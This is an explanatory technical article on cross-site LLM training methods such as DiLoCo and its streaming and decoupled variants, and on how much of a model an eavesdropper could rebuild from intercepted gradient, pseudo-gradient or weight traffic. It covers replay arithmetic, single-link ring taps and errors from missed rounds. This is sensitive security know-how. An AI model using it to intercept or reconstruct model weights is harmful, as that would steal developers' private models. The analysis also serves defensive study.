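# What intercepted gradient and synchronization traffic reveals about a model

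## What do sites send each other when they train one model together?

Distributed training across sites means training a single model on computers in several data centers. Developers have mostly trained large language models inside one data center, because the processors must exchange enormous amounts of data after every small adjustment to the model. Newer methods shrink or delay that exchange so that ordinary long-distance links can carry it. Because this traffic is derived from the model and its training data, someone who copies it may learn about both. How much they learn depends first on what the messages contain, which varies considerably between methods.

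### Weights and the training step

A language model is a long series of calculations that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of this list is the hidden dimension. The lists pass through dozens of layers, each with its own weights, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

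Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the model processes a batch of text. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, puts a typical batch at one million to ten million tokens. A formula called the loss measures how badly the model predicted each next token. A second pass, backward through the layers, calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The gradient is the list of these results, one number per weight. An optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so it stores two more numbers per weight.

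A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. Training it takes four to ten times that much memory, by the tutorial's estimate. That is more than one processor holds, so developers divide the work among processors even within a single building. Between buildings, they mostly divide either the data or the model's layers.

### Dividing the data or the layers

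In data parallelism, every site keeps a replica, a full copy of the model, and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The sites average their gradients, and each applies the same average to its replica, so the replicas stay identical. The sites must exchange gradients at every training step, and each gradient contains one number for every parameter in the model.

Sites usually do the averaging with an all-reduce, a procedure that sums or averages the machines' vectors and gives every machine the result. Suppose four sites form a ring and each cuts its gradient into four chunks. The chunks travel round the ring, and each site adds its own numbers to the chunks it receives, until each site holds one finished chunk. The finished chunks then travel round the ring until every site has all four. Avesani and colleagues derive that, for a gradient of size M and p machines, each machine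 sends 2(p − 1)/p × M, or 1.5 M for four sites. A tap on one link would catch partial sums at first, and later three of the four finished chunks. If the sites send everything to a hub instead, each site's whole gradient crosses its link to the hub, and the combined result comes back over the same link.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model. Each machine or site holds a consecutive run of layers, a stage: twelve layers apiece, say, if eight machines share the 96 layers of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. A stage passes its output, the activations, forward to the next. Once the last stage has computed the loss, a backward signal travels the other way, telling each stage how the loss would change if the activations it passed on had been slightly different. Neither the weights nor their gradients cross the boundary between stages. What crosses, in each direction, is a block of

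number of sequences × tokens per sequence × hidden dimension × bytes per value.

Avesani and colleagues work through both cases for a small model of about 128 million weights. Data parallelism exchanges a gradient of 256 megabytes (MB) per update. Pipeline parallelism moves about 50 MB forward and 50 MB back across each boundary for every 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Gradient traffic therefore grows with the size of the model, while activation traffic grows with the amount of text. Another technique, tensor parallelism, splits the arithmetic inside each layer. It needs about four all-reduces per layer in every pass forward and back, so engineers generally keep it on machines with very fast connections between them.

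### DiLoCo: training alone and comparing notes

A 200 GB gradient takes more than five minutes to send over a link of 5 gigabits per second, but the training step that produced it may have taken a few seconds. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) avoids an exchange after every step by letting each site train by itself for hundreds of steps. The method, described in *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), adapts an older technique for training on data that stays on people's phones. Synchronization round t goes as follows, where θ is the full list of weights and k is the number of sites.

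1. Every site begins from the same common weights, θₜ₋₁.
2. Site i takes H local steps on its own data with its own AdamW optimizer, contacting nobody, and arrives at weights θᵢ.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get its pseudo-gradient: Δᵢ = θₜ₋₁ − θᵢ.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. An outer optimizer turns the average into the next common weights, using Nesterov momentum: vₜ = μvₜ₋₁ + Δ, and then θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η(Δ + μvₜ).

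Only the averaging requires communication. The pseudo-gradient (called the "outer gradient" in Google's papers) is the old weights minus the new weights. Local steps go downhill, so this difference points uphill, as a gradient does. The vector v is the momentum, which carries over a decaying contribution from earlier rounds. μ sets how slowly that contribution fades, and η, the outer learning rate, sets how far the weights move. The equations for v and θ above follow the form common in training software.

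For example, if a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites train it to 0.90 and 0.94, their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. With the DiLoCo paper's settings, η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, and no momentum yet, v becomes 0.08 and the weight moves by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.106. Its new value is about 0.894, which is further from 1.00 than either site's value.

The details of that last step matter to anyone trying to follow the run from outside. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) writes the update with the opposite sign, as new weights minus old. It names Nesterov momentum as the optimizer but prints the rule for plain momentum, θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + ηvₜ, which lacks Nesterov's look-ahead term. Under the plain rule, the same messages would have moved the example weight by only 0.056.

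With eight sites and H = 500, Douillard and colleagues reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same compute and 500 times the communication. Sites sent data every few minutes, whereas standard methods send it every few hundred milliseconds. The models were small, with 60 to 400 million weights. Neither the gradients from individual local steps nor AdamW's running averages left the site.

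### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo lowers the total traffic, but each exchange still involves the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanging each fragment's pseudo-gradients at different steps, on a schedule fixed before training begins. With two fragments and H = 100, the sites exchange pseudo-gradients for one fragment at steps 100, 200, 300, and so on, and for the other at steps 150, 250, 350, and so on. Each fragment still goes through 100 local steps between exchanges, and the outer optimizer treats each fragment separately.

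Sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the result comes back a step or more later, a site either overwrites its local fragment or blends the two in a set proportion, so the replicas are never quite identical. The common weights consist of fragments that the sites updated at different times. Together these fragments still make a good model, which in one test had a loss of 2.67, compared with 2.77 for a single site's replica.

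Third, each site compresses its pseudo-gradient before sending it, rounding each value to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the rough magnitude. The receivers add up the values at full precision. To train a model with a billion weights on 25 billion tokens, Douillard and colleagues exchanged 1.1 terabytes (TB) in total, compared with 441 TB for data parallelism, with almost the same loss. The largest model they trained had 4 billion weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, they simulated only the timing, with 36 fragments and an exchange about every two steps.

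In both of these methods, a slow or broken site holds up all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google presented in April 2026, avoids this. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) call each independently training group of machines a learner and put a central synchronizer between the learners. After every local step, a learner sends the synchronizer a short report with its step number and, for each fragment, the steps it has taken and the tokens it has processed since the last update. When a fragment is due for an update, the synchronizer waits for a minimum number of reports (one was enough in most experiments, plus a short grace period) and pulls that fragment's current weights from the learners that reported. It subtracts them from its own earlier copy to get pseudo-gradients and combines these, giving more influence to learners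 that processed more tokens. It then takes the outer step and sends the fragment's new weights to the learners, which overwrite their old ones. With 24 fragments and H = 24, one fragment travels in each direction between learner and synchronizer at every step.

So the learners and the synchronizer exchange weights, while DiLoCo sites exchange weight differences. It is less clear whether weights cross the long-distance links. The synchronizer is split into shards, one for each learner, which run an all-reduce over the pseudo-gradients. The paper's bandwidth estimates count an all-reduce between data centers, which fits each shard being in the same data center as its learner. In that case, the weight fragments stay on site and the pseudo-gradients travel between sites. If the synchronizer were in one central place, the weight fragments would cross the long-distance links.

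Sites also sometimes send the whole model. A learner that joins midway or has been offline for a long time requests a full copy of the weights and AdamW state from a healthy peer, which amounts to three values for every weight in the model. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulates a different design, in which four sites send pseudo-gradients to a hub over long-haul fiber and receive the outer update in return. Random transmission errors made the replicas drift apart. In a long run on a toy task, resending the exact weights every ten rounds reduced the resulting loss penalty from about 29 percent to about 1 percent.

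These methods have had limited use outside simulation. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Studies disagree somewhat about the quality of the resulting models. Acker and colleagues found that a model of about 550 million weights did much worse in later fine-tuning after DiLoCo training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues put models of 5 billion weights through the same later training and got scores roughly level with conventional training, better on a mathematics test and slightly worse on a general knowledge test.

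### Weight broadcasts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds another kind of traffic. After a model has learned from existing text, developers often train it further by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same work as answering a user, and it can run on separate machines or at a separate site. Those machines need reasonably fresh weights, so the training machines broadcast new ones after every update or every few updates and receive the attempts back as text. A full broadcast for the 100-billion-weight model is 200 GB at 16 bits per weight, but a sparse broadcast, which contains only the weights that changed, can be far smaller.

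### Sizes and frequencies

The table compares the messages for an illustrative model of 100 billion weights. The activation figures assume a hidden dimension of 8,192 and one sequence of 4,096 tokens. Each size is one sender's payload, excluding all-reduce overhead.

| Message | Who sends it | How often | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Each replica, to the others or a hub | Every training step | 200 GB | 50 GB |
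| Pseudo-gradient, whole model (DiLoCo) | Each site, to the others or a hub | Once per H local steps, e.g. 500 | 200 GB | 50 GB |
| Pseudo-gradient, one of 36 fragments (Streaming DiLoCo) | Each site, to the others or a hub | About every 2 steps | 5.6 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Weights, one of 24 fragments (Decoupled DiLoCo) | Learner to synchronizer, and back | Every step | 8.3 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Weights, whole model | Trainers to inference machines; a healthy learner to a recovering one, with optimizer state on top | After one or more updates; after a long failure | 200 GB | 50 GB |
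| Activations | Each pipeline stage, to the next | Every sequence, forward | 67 MB | 17 MB |
| Backward signals | Each pipeline stage, to the one before | Every sequence, backward | 67 MB | 17 MB |

The small activation figures are slightly misleading because they cover only one sequence. A batch of about four million tokens contains 1,024 such sequences, so one pipeline boundary carries about 69 GB forward and the same amount back in every training step. Over 500 steps that comes to about 69 TB, while a DiLoCo site sends its 200 GB once.

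The figures in the 4-bit column are simple calculations, and only for pseudo-gradients is there evidence that training still works at that precision. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that 4-bit pseudo-gradients raised the loss by 0.09 percent compared with 16-bit ones. At 2 bits the loss rose by 32 percent, which is too much for that simple form of rounding to be usable.

### What an eavesdropper may have

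An eavesdropper copies the traffic between sites without altering it or taking part in the training. What she can do with the copies depends on four things, and she may have any combination of them.

What an eavesdropper can learn depends most on whether she can read the payloads, the contents of the messages. If she can't, she has only traffic metadata, meaning the messages' sizes, times, directions and addresses. If she can, she can read some information directly, such as the step and token counts that a Decoupled DiLoCo learner reports, if those reports cross a link she has tapped.

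Her recording may also have gaps. She may have started late, lost some messages, or tapped only one of several links, and on a ring a single link never carries every site's update separately. Training tolerates gaps well. When Douillard and colleagues randomly discarded half of the pseudo-gradients in DiLoCo, perplexity rose by only 2.1 percent. But a site that misses a round can continue from its own weights, which an eavesdropper doesn't have.

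The eavesdropper also needs the weights from which the run, or her recording of it, begins, because gradients and pseudo-gradients are only directions and differences to apply to those weights. A run may start from a published model, from random numbers, or from a private model that the developer has already trained for a while, as in the main DiLoCo experiments, where the sites took over after 24,000 steps of ordinary training. She might also capture a full set of weights during the run, from a recovering learner's download or a broadcast to inference machines.

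The last items are the architecture and the optimizer settings. With the architecture, she can match the numbers in a message to their layers. She cannot repeat the outer step without the settings, which include η, μ and the rule for combining the sites' updates. Published values do not vary wildly. The outer learning rate was 0.7 in DiLoCo, 0.4 in Streaming DiLoCo and 0.8 in the nanochat experiments. The combining rule can be harder to guess. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the synchronizer averages the lengths and directions of the pseudo-gradients separately for most of the model, but uses an ordinary average for the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors.

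Encryption normally hides the contents of the messages, so an eavesdropper on a well-protected link sees only metadata, which still shows the timing and volume of the exchanges. To make use of gradients, weights or activations, she usually needs a link with no encryption, a link whose encryption someone has broken, or a compromised device where the encryption ends and the messages are readable.

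## Can someone who reads every message rebuild the weights?

An eavesdropper can rebuild the weights if she has readable payloads, a recording without gaps, the starting weights and the optimizer settings. The training sites keep their replicas identical by applying the same updates to the same starting weights, and she can do the same. She doesn't need the training data or have to run the model, because the sites have already done the heavy computation of turning text into updates.

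### Adding up the updates

Let θ₀ be the starting weights and uₜ the change that round t makes to the common weights, so that uₜ = θₜ − θₜ₋₁. After T rounds,

θ_T = θ₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T.

This holds for any optimizer because the intermediate weights cancel out. For example, (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₁) = θ₂ − θ₀. But the u's are the updates the sites apply, which may differ from what they send. In DiLoCo, the sites send pseudo-gradients, and the outer optimizer turns their average, Δₜ, into the update uₜ = −η(Δₜ + μvₜ), where vₜ = μvₜ₋₁ + Δₜ. The momentum v starts at zero and depends only on the averages, so the eavesdropper can keep her own copy of it. If she has the correct θ and v before a round, she needs only the averaged pseudo-gradient to compute their new values.

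The table shows how one weight changes over two rounds with DiLoCo's published settings, η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. The formula is the Nesterov step that Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) give in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*.

| Round | Average Δ | Momentum v | Applied update u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 | −0.7 × (0.10 + 0.9 × 0.10) = −0.133 | 0.867 |
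| 2 | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.14 | −0.7 × (0.05 + 0.9 × 0.14) = −0.1232 | 0.7438 |

The second message is half the size of the first but moves the weight almost as far, because momentum carries over from round 1. An eavesdropper who subtracted the two messages from the starting weight would get 0.85, and one who used plain momentum would get 0.832. Over a long run, momentum multiplies the effect of each averaged pseudo-gradient by 1/(1 − μ) = 10, so with η = 0.7 each one moves the weight by seven times its own size. Any error in the eavesdropper's copy of a message is also multiplied by seven.

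The replay itself needs few resources. In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained for 64,000 local steps in 128 rounds, so an eavesdropper would have had 128 updates to apply. For a model with 100 billion weights, 128 averaged pseudo-gradients at 16 bits per value total 25.6 TB. She could apply each one as it arrived and then delete it, keeping only the weights and the momentum, which take 800 GB at 32 bits per value.

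Miahi and Belilovsky warn that adding up a long chain of differences accumulates small rounding errors, so the total generally doesn't match the true weights bit for bit. The eavesdropper avoids this if she repeats the sites' arithmetic in the same order and at the same precision, because she then makes the same rounding errors. The errors can be large if she keeps her running copy in BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, because it loses changes much smaller than 1/256 of a weight's size. A thousand updates of 0.001 would then leave a weight of 1.0 unchanged.

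### Weights, averages and separate contributions

How much she has to record depends on what the messages contain. If they contain weights, the latest complete set is the model, and she has nothing to add up. Federated averaging, the phone-training method that DiLoCo adapts, sends weights in its basic form. *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* (Zhu, Yao and Blaschko, 2023) points out that someone on the channel could intercept the weights both before and after a participant's local training. *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (Maity and Chakrabarti, 2025) rates the protection of a participant's model as zero when the participant uploads its weights. If the weight fragments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* cross a link she has tapped, she can also get the model from them, but she has to collect a recent copy of each fragment.

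If the messages contain the averaged update, the eavesdropper may need to read only one link, because every site has to end up with the same average. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) gives the rule for simple data-parallel training as Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η∇Wₜ, where W is the weights and ∇W is the gradient averaged over all the machines. Anyone with Wₜ, ∇Wₜ and η can compute the next weights. A hub may also run the outer optimizer and send back the finished update, as in the design Reddy simulated. The eavesdropper can then add these updates to the starting weights without knowing η or μ.

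If each message contains only one site's contribution, an eavesdropper needs every site's messages and the rule for combining them. *MaxModShift* (Kherani and Mitra, 2026) models one who listens to every participant's upload. In each round she scales each participant's weight change by that participant's share of the data, adds up the results, and applies the total to her own copy of the model. She has to listen in every round because each upload contains only the latest change. If site i sends its pseudo-gradient uncompressed, she can also compute θᵢ = θₜ₋₁ − Δᵢ, the private model that site had reached just before the exchange. She could not get this from the average alone.

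An eavesdropper can sometimes see every contribution by tapping a single connection. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights over the ordinary internet, with unvetted participants. Each participant uploaded a compressed pseudo-gradient to cloud storage. A program called a validator scored the uploads and chose which ones to use, and every participant downloaded the chosen ones and averaged them. The complete set therefore passed over each participant's connection, and one tap on any of those connections would have been enough to collect it.

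To replay that run, though, an eavesdropper would also have needed to know which uploads the validator chose in each round and how participants rescaled them, relative to their median size, so that no single upload could dominate. She would also have needed to know that the team lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 late in training, when progress stalled. If she had missed that change, every later update would have been 54 percent too large. Covenant-72B was an open run, so its participants had this information. In a private run, developers could make a change like this at every site without sending anything she would recognize.

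### Ordinary gradients and Adam

When sites exchange gradients at every step, the eavesdropper has to reproduce the optimizer that DiLoCo sites run privately, usually AdamW. With gₜ as the averaged gradient, its standard form is:

- mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ, the average of recent gradients
- sₜ = β₂sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ², the average of their squares
- θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − αₜ( m̂ₜ / (√ŝₜ + ε) + λθₜ₋₁ ), the new weight

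The terms m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and ŝₜ = sₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ) correct for the averages starting at zero. The learning rate at step t is αₜ, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of a slight pull on each weight towards zero.

The averages affect how far each weight moves. Suppose a weight receives gradients of 0.10 and then 0.05, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the values in Covenant-72B, and ignore ε and λ. The first step moves the weight by α, because m̂ and √ŝ are both 0.10. At the second step, m̂ is about 0.074 and √ŝ about 0.078, so the weight moves by 0.94α. Someone who had the right weights after the first step but empty averages would have moved it by a full α again. Someone with a complete recording can easily avoid this error, because both averages start at zero and depend only on the gradients, so she can compute them as she goes.

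She can't work out the learning rate from the gradients in the same way. Developers usually raise it at the start of training and then lower it gradually, and they sometimes change the schedule midway. Lidin and colleagues held AdamW's learning rate constant for 13,500 steps in the middle of training Covenant-72B because fewer participants than expected had joined and they needed a longer schedule. Someone replaying that run could ignore the change because AdamW ran only inside the sites, but she would have to know about it in a run that exchanged gradients at every step. Many runs also shrink any gradient whose total length exceeds a limit, and she would have to apply the same limit.

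Some large training runs use fully sharded data parallelism, in which each machine stores only a share of the weights and of the optimizer's averages. The machines then send each other weights as well as gradients at every step. If this traffic crossed a link between sites, an eavesdropper could copy the weights directly and would need the optimizer's averages only to continue the training.

### One tapped link in a ring

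A ring all-reduce is harder to read than traffic through a hub. In a ring of four sites numbered 0 to 3, each site sends to the next, and site 3 sends to site 0. The gradient is split into four chunks, C0 to C3, and the link from site 0 to site 1 carries six messages in every all-reduce. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the order of the last three in a four-processor example, and the order of the first three follows from it.

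| Message | Chunk | Sites included in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C0 | 0 |
| 2 | C3 | 3 and 0 |
| 3 | C2 | 2, 3 and 0 |
| 4 | C1 | All four |
| 5 | C0 | All four |
| 6 | C3 | All four |

A tap on this link therefore yields the finished sums for C1, C0 and C3 but never for C2. Site 1 finishes C2 by adding its own numbers to message 3, then passes the result to site 2. The finished chunk reaches site 0 last, and site 0 doesn't send it to site 1 because site 1 already has it.

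So she has the exact average for three quarters of the weights. AdamW and Nesterov momentum treat each weight separately, so she can replay the updates to those weights correctly without the rest, provided the run doesn't limit the length of the whole gradient. For the last quarter, she has the sum over three of the four sites. If she estimates the average by dividing that sum by three, her error is a quarter of the difference between her estimate and site 1's own numbers.

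The missing quarter would probably be spread across the model's layers. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, packs gradients into buckets, 25 MB each by default, and the all-reduce splits each bucket separately, so every bucket would have a gap.

A second tap on any other link in the ring supplies the missing chunk, because each link lacks a different one. The link from site 1 to site 2 lacks C3, the link from site 2 to site 3 lacks C0, and the link from site 3 back to site 0 lacks C1. With n sites, a single link lacks one nth of the average. The same is true of weights sent around a ring in fully sharded training, since they move the same way as the finished chunks.

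### Tests of replay

These conclusions follow arithmetically from the update rules. There appears to be no published experiment in which an outsider rebuilt a language model from recorded synchronization traffic. Kherani and Mitra simulated an eavesdropper on a linear regression with 60 weights, to test a defense in which participants distort their updates and tell the server, over a small secret channel, how to undo the distortion. Systems designed to rebuild a model from messages provide better evidence.

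One such system trained a model of 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds, again with unvetted participants. Each combined update consists only of signs, so every weight moves up or down by exactly the learning rate. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* that a participant that has fallen behind can catch up by loading an old copy of the model and applying the stored updates in order. An eavesdropper would follow the same procedure, but the paper describes it as a convenience of the design and reports no separate test of it.

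Miahi and Belilovsky did check the result, for messages that contain weights. They used reinforcement learning to train two models of 7 billion weights each, and sent the new weights over the public internet to the machines that generated the attempts. Most updates contained only the weights whose 16-bit values had changed, which reduced their size from 14 GB to about 108 MB. A machine that joined late downloaded the latest full copy and applied the later updates in order, overwriting old values with new ones. Checksums confirmed after every transfer that the receivers had exactly the trainer's weights. Rounding errors could not build up because overwriting involves no addition.

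The closest test of replaying gradients is Checkmate, a backup system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A network switch copies the averaged gradients passing between the training machines and sends them to separate "shadow" servers, which have no GPUs. These servers run the same training program, but they receive the gradients instead of computing them, then take the AdamW step with the same learning-rate schedule. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on language models of up to 13 billion weights. For a model of 6.7 billion weights, one 28-core server finished the optimizer step in about half a second, while a training step took more than two seconds. The researchers estimate that shadowing the full training of Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3 would take 166,000 server-hours. By comparison, 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, the scale they simulate, is about 21 million GPU-hours.

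They checked the copy's accuracy only on ResNet152, an image classifier with 60 million weights. Over 500 steps, they stopped training at every second step and restored the model from the shadow server, and the loss curve matched that of an uninterrupted run. In a separate test, they compared the weights and optimizer state on both sides after every step and found no difference to eight decimal places. The same arithmetic applies to a language model, so there is little reason to expect a different result, although small errors would have much more time to grow over hundreds of thousands of steps.

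Checkmate also gets help that an eavesdropper wouldn't have. The training machines mark each finished chunk so that the switch copies it exactly once, and they number the marked packets so that the shadow servers can put them in order. The network reserves capacity for the copies so that none are lost. An eavesdropper would have to separate finished chunks from partial sums herself and match each one to its place in the model. That looks laborious but feasible if she knows the software and its configuration. The shadow servers work out where each chunk belongs from the fixed order in which the communication software sends chunks, and she could do the same.

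## What if the starting weights are unknown or some messages are missed?

An eavesdropper who records every update but lacks the starting weights can add up the updates to get the exact difference between the final model and the starting one, but not the final model itself. If she guesses the starting weights, her copy of the final model is wrong by exactly the error in her guess. Recording for longer doesn't help, because each further update moves her copy and the true model by the same amount. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends monitoring differences between saved versions of the weights to detect training faults, because the subtraction removes the starting weights completely. Whether the eavesdropper's difference is of any use as a model depends on which weights the run started from.

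### Starting from a published model

Many runs fine-tune an existing model. If that model is open-weight, the eavesdropper can download the starting weights and replay the run as usual. She may have to work out which model it was, but few candidates will have the right size and shape. She can add the updates to each one and see which result produces sensible text.

Fine-tuning updates are of very little use without the base model, because fine-tuning barely moves the weights. Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, measured this for Laya, a model of 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions. The norm of its weights, taken as one long vector, is 1,427 (the norm is the square root of the sum of the squares). Fine-tuning on 2,818 examples changed the weights by a vector of norm 6.34, or 0.44 percent as much, yet raised accuracy on 743 test questions from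 72.9 to 92.6 percent. Someone who had the base model could add the updates to it and get the fine-tuned model exactly, but without the base she would have only that small change.

An eavesdropper who has the base model can get useful accuracy from only part of the fine-tuning change. When Khan and colleagues scaled the complete change down to half its size, accuracy reached 89.6 percent, and at a tenth it was 79.1 percent. Scaling down the change isn't quite the same as losing some of the messages, but the results suggest that an incomplete recording of a fine-tuning run is still useful.

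The base may not need to be exact either. The researchers also took the extra weight change that gave one fine-tuned version a particular skill and added it to two other versions, each about half a percent from the first. On average, this transferred 61 to 103 percent of the improvement, depending on the skill. An eavesdropper who knows only the public ancestor of a private starting model might therefore still get something useful. But these results come from one small model and short training runs, and longer runs would probably move the weights further.

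### Starting from random numbers

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, mostly centered on zero. If the eavesdropper doesn't know them, her simplest guess is that they are all zero, and her copy of the final model is then off by the starting weights. The relative error is the norm of the starting weights divided by the norm of the final weights. If training triples the norm, the relative error is one third.

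Some measurements suggest that the random starting weights become a small part of the total weights as training proceeds. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) tracked 104 saved versions of T5-base, a language model with 220 million weights, and found that the norm of the weights grew with the square root of the number of training steps. According to *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025), the spread of a language model's weights also grows during training, especially if the spread starts small, although weight decay (the slight pull towards zero in AdamW) limits the growth.

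Other evidence suggests that large models stay closer to their starting weights. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024) compared saved versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion weights. The larger the model, the more closely its weights at different stages of training pointed in the same direction. The paper also proves that, in the limit of very wide networks, the trained weights stay aligned with their random start. This is possible because a wide network can learn a lot through tiny changes to many weights. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) found only limited movement in the weights of a sequence classifier trained from scratch.

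Keeping the random starting weights secret may therefore protect a very large model better than a small one. No one appears to have published a test of how well a language model works after someone subtracts its random starting weights.

The eavesdropper may also be able to guess the starting weights. Training software generates the random numbers for them from a seed, a single integer, and the same seed in the same software gives the same numbers. Developers often choose a seed such as 0 or 42, so she could try the common ones and check each result, as she would with published models.

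She does better if the sites exchange ordinary gradients, because she then runs AdamW herself. At every step, AdamW multiplies the old weight by 1 − αₜλ and adds a term that depends only on the gradients. That term is the same for her as for the sites, so the error in her copy of any weight subject to decay is also multiplied by 1 − αₜλ. With an average learning rate of 0.0002 and λ = 0.1, about 14 percent of the original error in those weights is left after 100,000 steps and 2 percent after 200,000.

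Weight decay doesn't correct a wrong starting guess with DiLoCo, because the decay happens inside the sites and is already included in their updates. Suppose decay alone pulls a weight from 0.5 to zero. The updates for that weight add up to −0.5, so an eavesdropper who guessed that it started at zero ends up at −0.5. If she had been replaying ordinary gradients, her copy would correctly have stayed at zero.

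### Starting to record midway

If the eavesdropper starts recording late, the weights she is missing belong to a private model that has already learned a great deal. She can't recreate them by guessing a random seed, and if she sets them to zero, she loses everything the model had learned before she started. The later she starts, the less of the model's learning the remaining updates are likely to contain. In T5-base, for example, the weights in successive saved versions soon pointed in almost the same direction. She has the same problem if the sites start from a private model that has already been trained, as in the main DiLoCo experiments.

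If she doesn't know the starting weights, she can use a complete copy of the weights from any other moment during her recording. She can add the later updates to it to get later versions, or subtract the earlier ones to get earlier versions. If the developer publishes the final model and she knows the updates the sites actually applied, she can work backwards to every earlier version since she began recording.

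### Missed rounds and lost momentum

Those updates are harder to work out if the eavesdropper starts late, because in DiLoCo they depend on momentum from rounds she didn't see. Take the weight that went from 1.000 to 0.867 and then to 0.7438, with η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. Suppose she obtains the correct weight after round 1 but missed that round's message, so she starts with a momentum of 0 instead of 0.10. In round 2 she reads the average pseudo-gradient, 0.05, correctly. Her momentum becomes 0.05, and she moves the weight by −0.7 × (0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05) = −0.0665, to 0.8005, which is 0.0567 too high.

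The error keeps growing even if she misses nothing else, because the momentum from round 1 shrinks by only a tenth each round and she never applies what is left of it. After n rounds, her error is 0.567 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Rounds read since the gap | Error in the weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.108 |
| 5 | 0.232 |
| 10 | 0.369 |
| 50 | 0.564 |
| Limit | 0.567 |

If she had only the original starting weight and missed round 1, the error would approach 0.70, of which 0.133 is the weight's movement in round 1 and 0.567 comes from momentum in later rounds. So 81 percent of a message's effect on the weights comes after its own round.

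The error in her momentum estimate shrinks to less than 10 percent of its original size after 22 rounds and less than 1 percent after 44, but the error in her weights doesn't correct itself. It therefore makes sense for her to keep recording after a gap, because if she later gets a full copy of the weights, her momentum will already be nearly right. If she gets full copies from before and after a single round, she can calculate the momentum after that round directly by rearranging u = −η(Δ + μv) to v = (−u/η − Δ)/μ. For round 2 of the example, this gives (0.1232/0.7 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.14, the true value.

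The sites cope with lost messages far better than the eavesdropper does. A site that misses a round computes its next updates from its own weights, so further training makes up for the loss. The eavesdropper's copy isn't corrected this way, because the updates she records were computed from the sites' weights, not hers.

She may also miss the messages from just one site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that pseudo-gradients from different learners are almost at right angles, except in the embedding, so she can't fill in the missing messages from the other sites' messages. If eight sites send pseudo-gradients of equal length at right angles, leaving one out of the average causes an error 35 percent as long as the true average.

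Losing one ordinary gradient matters much less than losing a DiLoCo message, because it covers one step of training rather than several hundred. The missing gradient's effect on AdamW's running averages mostly fades within about 50 steps, and weight decay slowly removes the resulting error in the weights.

### Tapping one direction of one link

Maity and Chakrabarti analyze an eavesdropper with much less access, in federated learning. In each round, a server sends the current model to randomly selected clients, which train it on their own data and report back. The eavesdropper taps only the uplink from one client to the server and tries to learn that client's version of the model. The server selects the client with probability p in each round, and she knows when it does. When the client is selected, she intercepts its message with probability γ.

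They define protection as the expected squared distance between the client's weights and the eavesdropper's estimate of them, E‖x_client − x_eavesdropper‖², and ask what it approaches as training continues. If it approaches zero, the eavesdropper ends up with the client's model.

If the client sends its whole model, protection is zero for any γ above zero. Each interception replaces the eavesdropper's entire estimate, so the messages she missed earlier don't matter. Even if she catches only 1 percent of messages, she waits for just 100 on average. Her copy then grows outdated until the next interception, but the model hardly changes towards the end of training, so an old copy is almost as good as a new one by then.

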